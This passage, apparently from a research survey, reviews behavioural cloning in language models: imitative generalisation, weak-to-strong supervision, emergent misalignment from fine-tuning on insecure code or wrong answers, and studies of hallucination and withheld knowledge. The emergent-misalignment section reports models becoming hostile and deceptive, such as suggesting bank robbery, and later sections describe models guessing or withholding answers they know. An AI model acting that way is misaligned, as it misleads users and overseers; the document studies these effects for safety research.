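One proposed solution is to give the human the model's knowledge before cloning the human. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains a simplified version of this idea, which comes from Paul Christiano. Its example uses labelled dog photographs in which every husky stands on snow. The developer wants labels for a second set, where some huskies stand on grass. A neural network may learn that white pixels in the lower half mean "husky", because that rule fits the labelled photographs perfectly. The people who could label the second set don't know the breeds, but they know that a breed name refers to the dog and not the ground.

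The method looks for a written guide, g, that people find plausible and that explains the labels. It chooses the guide with the largest value of

log P_human(g) + Σ log P_human(cᵢ | xᵢ, g),

where P_human(g) is how plausible people find the guide before seeing the data, and P_human(cᵢ | xᵢ, g) is the probability that they would give to label cᵢ for photograph xᵢ if they trusted the guide. The procedure has four steps:

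1. People judge the plausibility of various guides, and of various labels given a photograph and a guide. Two models learn to predict these judgements.
2. A search finds the guide with the highest total score according to the two models.
3. As the search reaches unfamiliar kinds of guide, people judge samples of those as well, and the developer retrains the two models.
4. People use the winning guide to label photographs from the second set, and a final model learns to imitate them.

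Suppose people find "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" a thousand times as plausible as the rule about white pixels. Both rules explain the labels equally well, so the dog rule remains a thousand times as plausible. But if the labelled set contained four photographs whose labels were each ten times as probable under the pixel rule, the pixel rule would become ten times as plausible as the dog rule. Enough data can therefore overturn the human's prior beliefs. In the ideal case, the result is what the human would believe after a correct Bayesian update on all the labelled data.

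The last step is still behavioural cloning, but it is safer than usual because the demonstrator now has the relevant knowledge. People also label photographs from the same set that the final model will work on, so the model does not have to generalise to a new kind of case.

The post presents this as a research proposal, and several problems remain unsolved. Searching over long texts is hard because a text can't be improved by small numerical adjustments, as a network's weights can. A guide to everything a large model knows would be too long for anyone to read, though other AI systems might help people consult it. The hardest problem is that some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. According to the post, written instructions probably couldn't convey what a model knows about how proteins fold.

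The guide could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, so that people can leave low-level steps such as detecting edges to the network. But the notes may be wrong. A part that detects snow could have the note "detects huskies" and fit the labelled data just as well. To catch this, people would have to notice that nothing about ears, tail or coat feeds into that part, and it is unclear whether they could do this for a network whose knowledge goes far beyond theirs.

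### Strong students and weak supervisors

Whether a more capable model really copies a less capable supervisor is a question for experiments. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models as stand-ins for people. Their team at OpenAI included Gao. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a large model on those labels. They also fine-tuned the large model on correct answers to see what it could do with good supervision. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

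(student − supervisor) / (large model trained on correct answers − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75%, and the large model trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would score 60% and recover none of it.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and differed in pre-training computation by up to seven orders of magnitude. In almost every combination, the student did better than its supervisor. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the weakest supervisors and over 40% in some closely matched pairs. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, which is the closest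 of the three tasks to supervising an assistant.

The students also copied their supervisors' mistakes. In many cases, they agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, at least 10% of all answers must be shared errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every training example once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. Finding that moment required the correct answers, so early stopping helped diagnose the problem but was not a usable method.

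Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a term to the training objective. The term rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, including those that contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the median share recovered on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. No method they tried, including this one, worked in all three settings.

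Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students. This is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues give two reasons why learning from human supervisors might be harder. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so they may imitate human errors much more easily than those of a small network. The student had also been trained on text by people who could do these tasks well, which won't be possible for abilities that no human has.

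### Which errors the student inherits

The cloning formula helps explain why a student can do better than its supervisor. Suppose the staff do know the tenants but carelessly take a random 10% of parcels to the wrong door. The model also knows the right doors, so the ideal clone matches the recordings by choosing the right door with probability 0.9. If the developer makes the clone always take its most probable action, it never makes a mistake.

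Whether the clone copies a consistent mistake can depend on how many recordings it learns from. Suppose one tenant has moved to the back of the building, and the staff keep delivering to the front. The model knows about the move, but every recording for that tenant shows the front door, and with enough recordings the clone will go there too. With only a few, it may instead follow the general pattern that parcels go where the tenant is. Burns and colleagues likewise note that unlimited weak labels should in theory produce perfect imitation. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups the usual explanations for the student's advantage into greater capacity, stronger regularisation (a penalty on complicated solutions) and early stopping. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes from its error bounds that developers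 should avoid training the student for too long, and adds that the supervisor must be reasonably accurate and calibrated.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) quotes an inequality that earlier theorists proved:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε).

The misfit is the distance between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels, and ε is a remainder that depends on the problem. If the supervisor's error is 0.30, the misfit 0.12 and ε 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.20. A larger misfit lowers this bound because the theory usually assumes that the student can represent the truth but not all of the supervisor's mistakes. A student that can also represent the mistakes may have no misfit, in which case the inequality doesn't guarantee that it improves on the supervisor.

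A supervisor's accuracy alone does not reveal which case applies. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for students that learn linearly from their labels and for squared error. Such a student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. For the simplest kind of student,

student's error = A + inherited part of the supervisor's error,

where A is the error that would remain even with correct labels. In one of their examples, supervisors with an average error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in another. A simple division that gives these figures is A = 2 with the supervisor's error split into parts of 4 and 1. If the student filters out the larger part, it ends at 2 + 1 = 3, and if it inherits that part, it ends at 2 + 4 = 6.

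More examples without correct answers cannot show whether training on a supervisor's labels will help or hurt either. Li and Cai construct two situations that look the same in everything observable, but training on the supervisor's labels lowers the error by 3 in one and raises it by 1 in the other. A limited number of correct labels can distinguish the two. Their proofs do not cover the full fine-tuning of a language model, which is not linear in this sense, but they support the distinction in the parcel example. A capable student can represent a human habit that follows a simple rule, even when the habit is an error.

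Later experimental work has not solved the problem. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students trained by weak supervisors still perform worse than models trained on correct answers, and that confidently wrong labels can do severe damage in situations unfamiliar to the student. It proposes learning which labels to trust. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) looks for cases in which the strong model is confidently wrong while the weak one is uncertain. The more capable student is overconfident in these cases, so knowing more overall does not guarantee that its miscalibration will always be towards caution.

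### Learning to be a speaker who misleads

A model that can tell its training answers are wrong might learn something about who would give such answers, as well as the answers themselves. *The persona selection model* describes the hypothesis that language models learn to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Under this hypothesis, example answers are evidence about the character who gives them, and an answer the model has good reason to reject could come from someone who is mistaken, joking or lying.

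Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o became hostile and deceptive on unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to bad advice. GPT-4o wrote questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and the researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on each kind of answer for each subject. The wrong answers caused broad misalignment in every subject, while the correct ones caused none. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than the obviously wrong ones.

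Wang and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning. In ordinary text, one of the patterns that grew stronger was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this pattern to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. This is causal evidence for the persona explanation, at least in GPT-4o.

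Much of that advice could hurt someone who followed it, so the models might have been reacting to harm and not to falsehood. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) used wrong answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, with no harmful content. They had a model write wrong answers and then rewrite them to be more wrong, and sorted the results into five levels. For a problem whose answer is 108, a mildly wrong answer is 110, while a severely wrong one is 240, based on a misreading of the question. Qwen3.6-27B gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated test questions after fine-tuning on the mildest errors in mathematics, and to over 60% after fine-tuning on the most severe.

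In all four subjects, the less the model had believed the answers beforehand, the more misaligned it became. Afterwards it gave wrong answers when it wrote freely, but still assigned more probability to the true ones in multiple-choice questions. Severe errors are also more absurd than mild ones, so this comparison alone does not show that disbelief caused the misalignment.

A second experiment comes closer to separating the two. The researchers chose 12 recent events whose real outcome the model strongly favoured, and trained it to assert a false outcome. One set of training answers came from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit it. The other came from a model given a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. The training data left out both the instructions and the story. For 11 of the 12 events, the story-based answers caused less misalignment, and the model trained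 on them usually believed the false outcome more. The two sets also differed in wording, so belief may not explain all of the difference in misalignment. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset, so a developer who screens for harmful content would probably miss these datasets.

Other researchers dispute how general the effect is and what causes it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs that showed it, the model had learned at least 90% of the task before the misalignment appeared, so stopping early could have avoided it. But when the researchers used adversarial prompts, one early-stopped model behaved much like the fully trained version. *Conditional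 misalignment* (2026) reports a similar problem with other remedies, which can leave misbehaviour that appears only in contexts resembling the training data.

The size threshold does not apply to bad advice. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning, and misaligned ones more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. They found that a test question elicited more misbehaviour the closer it was to the training examples in the original model's internal representation, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour. They also found no single direction of misalignment that transferred between models. Their result makes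 the spread of misbehaviour more predictable, but it does not explain away the effect of harmless arithmetic errors on unrelated questions.

### Does honest error have the same effect?

In the experiments on wrong answers described so far, a model produced the errors on purpose. People who make honest mistakes show a different pattern, with more errors on hard questions than on easy ones. Suppose an honest writer gets 30% of hard questions and 1% of easy ones wrong, while a writer who wants to mislead gets 90% of both wrong. Each wrong answer to a hard question multiplies the odds that the writer is misleading by 3, but each right answer divides them by 7. Ten hard questions with three wrong answers therefore shift the odds towards honesty by a factor of about 30,000. A single wrong answer to an easy question multiplies the odds that the writer is misleading by 90.

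Wang and colleagues trained models on human-written data, including 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions and 6,000 insecure functions from real software. Some of the resulting models scored as misaligned, but they were also rambling and incoherent, and training on good human answers had much the same effect. Among models that remained coherent, misalignment was below 1% for every human dataset. The internal pattern linked to dubious characters was not very active either. Training on human answers that GPT-4o had lightly rewritten produced less incoherence and misalignment, which suggests that unfamiliar style had caused much of both.

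This is the most direct evidence on honest error, and it is reassuring. The proportion of errors also matters. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct answers with deliberately wrong ones, they saw mild misalignment once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code only once 75% was wrong. Harmful content is therefore not necessary for the broader effect, but ordinary human mistakes have not been shown to produce it.

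The reassurance may weaken as models improve, because a model that knows far more than its demonstrators will find many of their hard questions easy. If it judges the writer by its own sense of difficulty, an honest mistake will look deliberate. The results of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues are consistent with this, since misalignment rose with the model's disbelief. Wang and colleagues gave their human answers to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a stronger model might confidently reject many more of them.

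## Is this why language models state falsehoods with confidence?

Behavioural cloning is probably part of the reason. Fine-tuning a model on answers it doesn't know teaches it how to respond to unfamiliar questions, and if those answers are always specific, it learns to guess. Fine-tuning can also make a model forget facts it knew, but that seems to have a different main cause. A model would also invent some facts without any fine-tuning.

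Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination, but they don't all count the same errors. Some count any false statement, while others count only wrong answers to questions the model previously answered correctly. The difference matters here because cloning a better-informed human should mainly affect questions whose answers the model never knew.

### Schulman's hypothesis

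John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, linked hallucination to behavioural cloning in a 2023 talk. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he described a pre-trained model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a function that reads answers off this graph. Suppose an example answer gives *Solo* as the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the graph contains that title, the model learns to report facts from the graph. If it doesn't, the model learns to name a film even when the graph lacks the answer. The people who write the examples usually can't tell these cases apart, because the answer is correct in both.

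This is Gao's argument applied to facts, with the question as x and the fact the writer knew as z. Yoav Goldberg (2023), a researcher in natural language processing, restated it in a post titled *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. He limits the argument to questions that call on the model's own knowledge, so it doesn't apply when the user supplies a text containing the answer or asks for a story. When a model is trained on an answer it doesn't know, he argues, it may memorise that one answer, which he considers harmless but of little use. Or it may learn a general lesson, which can only be to make something up.

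The model being trained can also know more than the one it copies. When Goldberg was writing, some developers were fine-tuning small public models on the outputs of OpenAI's models. He pointed out that a small model might copy a refusal to answer when it knew the fact and OpenAI's model did not. It would then learn to withhold facts as well as to invent them.

Schulman and Goldberg both expected reinforcement learning to help, because it scores answers that the model produces, and invented answers usually score badly. Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. One reader cited the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in which models trained only on demonstrations hallucinated less than the original model and less than models with further reinforcement learning. Another replied that the advantage over the models with further reinforcement learning appeared only in the largest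 model. The other objection was that fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, so the model could store the new fact, as it does in pre-training.

### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They used short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out what the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers drawn at random according to its probabilities, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

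| Category | What the model did before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Its most probable answer was correct with every prompt | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Its most probable answer was correct with some prompts | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Only some of the randomly drawn answers were correct | 17% |
| Unknown | It never gave the correct answer | 36% |

The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size that contained different shares of Unknown questions, always with the correct answers. The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on fresh questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the unknown examples made little difference to accuracy. After 50 passes the model had learned every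 example, and its accuracy had fallen more if the dataset contained more unknown examples.

A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, as shares of the dataset. In a half-and-half mixture, learning all the unknown answers should cost 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. Accuracy for this mixture did fall by 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%. The effect was weaker but similar for seven kinds of question that did not appear in the training data. Learning where some unfamiliar places are could therefore make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

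The damage was greatest when the dataset contained only unknown facts. Accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. A dataset of MaybeKnown facts caused almost no loss. It also gave the best overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown facts. This fits Schulman's picture of fine-tuning as practice in reading out knowledge, since the model gained most from practising on facts it could recall only some of the time.

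Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model learned to produce answers its knowledge did not support. But in the half-and-half experiment, it answered every test question both before and after the decline, so it had not become more willing to guess, and wrong answers must have replaced correct ones. The model may have learned to answer without using what it knew, or learning the new facts may have damaged its knowledge of old ones. Their experiment, which used a single model, doesn't distinguish between these explanations. They found that replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented the decline on the questions the model still answered.

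### What models do with unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked directly at questions that a model can't answer. They reasoned that the model can still reduce its training loss on such questions by learning one "blind guess" for all of them. The best blind guess is the distribution P that minimises

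Σ loss(P, sᵢ),

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples and sᵢ is the response or reward attached to each. In supervised fine-tuning, P gives each response its frequency among those examples. This is the averaged policy of a clone that can tell only that a question is unfamiliar.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the original model gave the correct option a probability below about 70%. Half of the training questions were unfamiliar. The answers to these were spread evenly over the four letters in one dataset and split evenly between B and C in the other. As test questions became less familiar, the probabilities from the model trained on the first dataset approached 25% for each letter, while those from the model trained on the second approached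 50% for B and 50% for C. On familiar questions, both models favoured the correct letter.

A second experiment used trivia questions with free answers, and three sets of training examples:

- When every example had its correct answer, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- When the unfamiliar examples had the answer "I don't know", the model increasingly said this instead.
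- When the same number of examples had the answer "I don't know", but the researchers chose them at random, the model said it equally often whether or not a question was familiar.

The random version supports the other half of Schulman's hypothesis, because the model learned to withhold answers that it could have given. Comparing it with the version that marked only unfamiliar questions shows that the model had a usable sign of its own ignorance. Under the Codex paper's definition, whether a guessing clone counts as misaligned depends partly on whether it has such a sign. Similar experiments with another model, Mistral 7B, gave similar results.

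Whether reinforcement learning reduced guessing depended on the reward for abstaining. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random choice among four options earned 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. On unfamiliar questions, models increasingly guessed when abstaining also earned −3, and increasingly abstained when it earned 0.

For long answers, developers often train a reward model to predict how good an answer is, and this model can have the same problem. If its training examples come from a more knowledgeable system, they contain true statements that the reward model can't verify, and it learns to rate unfamiliar statements highly. Kang and colleagues found this with examples from GPT-3.5. They avoided it by taking the examples from the reward model's own base model, because that model's statements on unfamiliar subjects are mostly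 false. In a 2024 version of their paper, 47% of the facts in generated biographies were true after ordinary fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning raised this to 53% with the first kind of reward model and 64% with the second. For plots of books and films, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%.

The experiments show that developers can control how a model guesses by choosing the answers to unfamiliar training questions. They don't show that guessing begins in fine-tuning, because the comparisons included no model trained without unfamiliar questions.

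### When every fact of one kind is new

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, controlled what the model knew by inventing people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They further pre-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on facts about some of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions about all four attributes.

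In one set of runs, all the fine-tuning questions about one attribute were about people the model had never encountered, while the questions about the other three attributes were about people it had encountered. The model's accuracy on new questions about the first attribute fell by more than half, even though it had learned the answers before fine-tuning. Accuracy also fell on the other attributes and on questions about the real world, but by less.

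The effect depended on whether familiar examples of the same kind remained in the data. If they did, accuracy fell gradually until the new facts dominated. If the researchers removed them, even a few new facts severely reduced accuracy. For example, 50 questions about where unfamiliar people studied do more harm if they are the only questions about universities than if the data also includes 950 such questions about familiar people.

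The cloning account predicts this. If every training question about universities is about someone the model doesn't know, the model can ignore the name and guess a common university with little increase in training loss. Familiar examples discourage this, because the model can use the name to find the right answer. Rehearsal could also explain the result, since the familiar examples may simply keep the model from forgetting old facts.

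Dang and colleagues also measured how strongly the model attended to the person's name as it began its answer. Training on new facts weakened this attention, and accuracy fell with it. Adding a few familiar examples at the end of training largely restored both, although these examples did not include the people in the test. This suggests that the model still contained many of the old facts but had stopped using the name to find them. The evidence about attention is a correlation, however, so weaker attention could be a symptom of the errors rather than their cause.

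### Interference between similar facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, compared three explanations for the loss of known facts:

- **Cloning.** The model learns to answer whether or not it knows. Any unknown facts should then do similar damage.
- **Limited capacity.** New facts push out old ones. The damage should then be widespread and grow with the number of new facts.
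- **Interference.** Storing a new fact alters what the model has stored about similar things. The damage should then depend on how much the new names resemble the old ones.

Researchers taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B which countries invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The number of new facts ranged from a thousand to a million, and the model learned all of them in every case. They then tested it on real facts that it had known well before this training and that were not in the training data.

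A million facts about name-like places reduced accuracy on these real facts by 39 points, compared with about 4 points for a million facts about random identifiers. Whether the countries in the answers were real, invented or random strings made almost no difference.

The researchers also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. They measured how closely the original model's internal representations of each kind of name resembled those of real cities, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction.

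| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities before training | Points lost after 10,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Invented name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Invented name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Invented name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model's store of facts as a matrix W. The score of answer y for place x is

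s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W k_x,

where k_x is the model's representation of the place and u_y is the direction that stands for the answer. The model gives the answer with the highest score. Learning a fact about a new place j changes W, and this changes the scores for an old place h in proportion to the overlap k_j · k_h.

Suppose, using exaggerated numbers, that a model scores Italy 2 points above Greece as the location of Milan, and that learning Bergadena is in Greece raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 4 points. If the two places overlap by 0.7, Greece also gains 2.8 points for Milan, and the model now puts Milan in Greece. If they overlap by only 0.1, Greece gains 0.4 points and the model still puts Milan in Italy. When the model learns many new facts, the risk of forgetting an old one rises with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with it, and falls with the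 correct answer's initial lead.

The formula gives the right order within the table but not across different numbers of facts, at least with the similarities measured there. A million identifiers with a similarity of 0.45 have a total squared overlap of at least 200,000, while 10,000 invented names can't exceed 10,000. The formula would predict more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused a loss of about 4 points and the names caused a loss of 10.3. The relevant overlap must be narrower than this similarity, perhaps because all of a model's representations have some direction in common. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative.

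### Freezing and self-distillation

Kaplan and colleagues tested two ways to prevent the loss, this time with real facts. Their training set contained 8,000 questions that the model could answer reliably and 8,000 that it could not answer at all. Under standard fine-tuning, accuracy on held-out known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy stayed high when the training set left out the unknown facts.

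One remedy is to freeze some of the model's parameters so that training can't change them. Attention layers carry information between positions in a text, while feed-forward layers process each position separately and hold much of a model's factual knowledge. When the researchers trained only the attention layers, the model learned to answer in the right format but stored almost no new facts, and it kept the old ones. This suits a developer who wants to teach only a style of answering. In two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training all the attention parameters still caused forgetting, so the researchers had to restrict training to one type of weight matrix within those layers.

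The other remedy, self-distillation, allows the model to learn new facts. The teacher is a copy of the model saved after one pass through the known examples. Unlike the teachers that see a reference solution, this one has no information that the student lacks. Training then minimises

loss on the example answers + λ × KL(teacher ‖ student),

where the second term measures how far the student's next-token probabilities have moved from the teacher's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A student can raise the probability of a new answer but pays for disturbing the rest of the distribution. With this penalty, accuracy on the held-out facts fell by only about 2 points.

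| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Standard, without unknown facts | – | 95.8% |

Limiting changes to the weights themselves worked less well, and the best such method preserved 83.4% of the held-out facts. In the experiments with invented places, applying the penalty to only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position was enough to cut the loss from about 10 points to 3. Applying it to 76 random tokens did not help. The penalty therefore seems to work by protecting the most likely competing answers, which is where the interference occurs according to the matrix account.

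The researchers then fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. Accuracy on known facts fell from its peak by 7.4 points with standard training, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 when they trained only the attention layers. But the model given standard training finished 2.6 points below the original, a small net loss of about six of the 229 test questions.

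### How much this refutes

The results for random identifiers are strong evidence against the limited-capacity explanation, since a million new facts displaced almost nothing. The results for name-like places contradict Goldberg's assumption that memorising an unknown answer is harmless.

Kaplan and colleagues say that the contrast between names and identifiers is hard to reconcile with a purely behavioural account. The contrast does refute the idea that any unknown answer teaches a model to guess about everything. But a clone learns what to do in particular situations, and a string such as "Loc_fcfb46ee" doesn't look like an ordinary question about a city. A habit of guessing about Bergadena should spread to Milan more easily than a habit of guessing about an identifier would. Dang and colleagues found that errors spread mainly between questions with similar wording, which also fits this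 version of the cloning account. The steady rise in forgetting with similarity therefore doesn't show whether a purely behavioural account is right.

The freezing experiment is better evidence against cloning as the cause of forgetting. When only its attention layers were trained, the model learned about 1% of the 8,000 unknown answers in its training set. Cloning should teach guessing most strongly in this case, because the model could not lower its loss by memorising. Yet the model answered 93.1% of the held-out questions correctly, so training on unknown answers did little harm when the model did not memorise them. But the training set also contained known facts of the same kinds, and Dang and colleagues found much less damage in that case than when every fact of one kind was new.

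None of this tests whether cloning teaches a model to guess about things it never knew. Kaplan and colleagues use "hallucination" only for a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. The attention-only model still failed on 99% of the unknown questions in its training data, which contained no examples of abstaining. Schulman's hypothesis is about such errors, but Kaplan and colleagues count them as a success for freezing because they show that the model stored no new facts.

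### Errors from pre-training and grading

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models would produce falsehoods even if every training text were true and nobody fine-tuned them. They asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Pre-training adjusts a model until its probabilities match those of the training text. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would match the text very badly. To estimate how many errors a well-matched model must make, Kalai and colleagues turn it into a classifier. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E. Its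 test consists half of valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half of random false ones. They prove that

error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the classifier) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the text. They argue that δ is small after pre-training. (This is calibration as a forecaster of text, and not the kind that Gao says a clone lacks.)

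If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, a model with no information about the date gives each of the 365 possible statements about it a probability of 1/365. One of these statements is true and 364 are false. The probability is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It is therefore wrong about the true statements, which make up half the test, and its error rate is ½. As δ is zero here, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate when it names a date is almost the same, at 364/365.

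Developers can't count the facts missing from the training data, but they can estimate the number from the facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and colleagues (2025) expect a pre-trained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. An earlier result by Kalai and Santosh Vempala (2024) covered only text produced without a prompt, and the 2025 analysis extends it to include questions and the option of saying "I don't know". As *Innovation* (2026) points out, the 2024 framework has no separate notion of truth. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates, in this sense, whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain.

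They also argue that later training doesn't remove the errors because most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains when unsure, it scores 60. If it always guesses, it scores 64 on average and makes 36 false statements. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to prefer a model that guesses. This is an argument from incentives, but Kang and colleagues saw the same effect in training, where their models learned to guess when a wrong answer and an abstention earned the same reward.

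Kalai and colleagues' account of pre-training can fit with the cloning explanation. If pre-training counts as cloning, as Gao thinks, the model is cloning people who wrote birthdays on web pages. Those people knew the dates, and a model that matches their pages states a date just as plainly. The theorem then puts a lower limit on how often the date is wrong. More data can help here, unlike in the parcel example, because a model can learn a birthday that appears often enough, whereas the delivery clone never receives the information about the doors. The account conflicts with the idea that fine-tuning is the main source of the problem. The argument about grading concerns a separate cause, since it involves no demonstrations.

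### Which observations each account explains

The InstructGPT comparison is some evidence against Schulman's hypothesis, because training on demonstrations reduced hallucination. Demonstrations can do this by teaching a model to use what it knows, even if they also teach it to guess about the rest. The comparison also shows that the model already hallucinated often before this training, as Kalai and colleagues would expect. The other findings divide as follows, where "cloning" means only imitating answers during fine-tuning.

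| Observation | Cloning | Interference | Pre-training and grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model hallucinated more than one trained on demonstrations (InstructGPT) | No | No | Yes |
| Responses to unfamiliar questions follow those in the unfamiliar training examples (Kang and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| A model withholds answers it knows after training on misplaced "I don't know" answers (Kang and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
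| Models guess when a wrong answer costs no more than abstaining (Kang and colleagues) | No | No | Yes |
| New facts about similar names cause more forgetting (Kaplan and colleagues) | Only if guessing spreads between similar questions | Yes | No |
| Unknown answers do little harm while the model has not stored them (Gekhman and colleagues; Kaplan and colleagues) | No | Yes | No |
| A few familiar examples restore much of the lost accuracy (Dang and colleagues) | Yes | Only if the old facts survive but are harder to retrieve | No |

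## Do cloned models ask, look things up and express doubt when they should?

Gao's argument about false statements also implies that a clone will ask questions, look things up and voice doubt as often as the people it copied, regardless of how much it knows. A full test would compare how often the demonstrators sought information, how often the clone does, and how often a system with the clone's knowledge should. Most studies measure only one or two of these rates. The models they test have usually been trained further after fine-tuning on demonstrations, so a failure to ask may have nothing to do with cloning.

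### Clarifying questions

People in conversation keep checking that they have understood each other, which linguists call grounding. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared people and GPT-3.5 at the same points in 300 conversations. In each conversation, one person gave emotional support, taught English or tried to persuade someone to donate money. Given the conversation up to one of that person's turns, GPT-3.5 wrote its own version of the turn. GPT-4 then looked for clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". On average, these were 77.5% less common in GPT-3.5's turns. Clarifying questions made up 3.1% of human turns and 0% of GPT-3.5's in emotional support, and 3.8% and 0.6% in English lessons.

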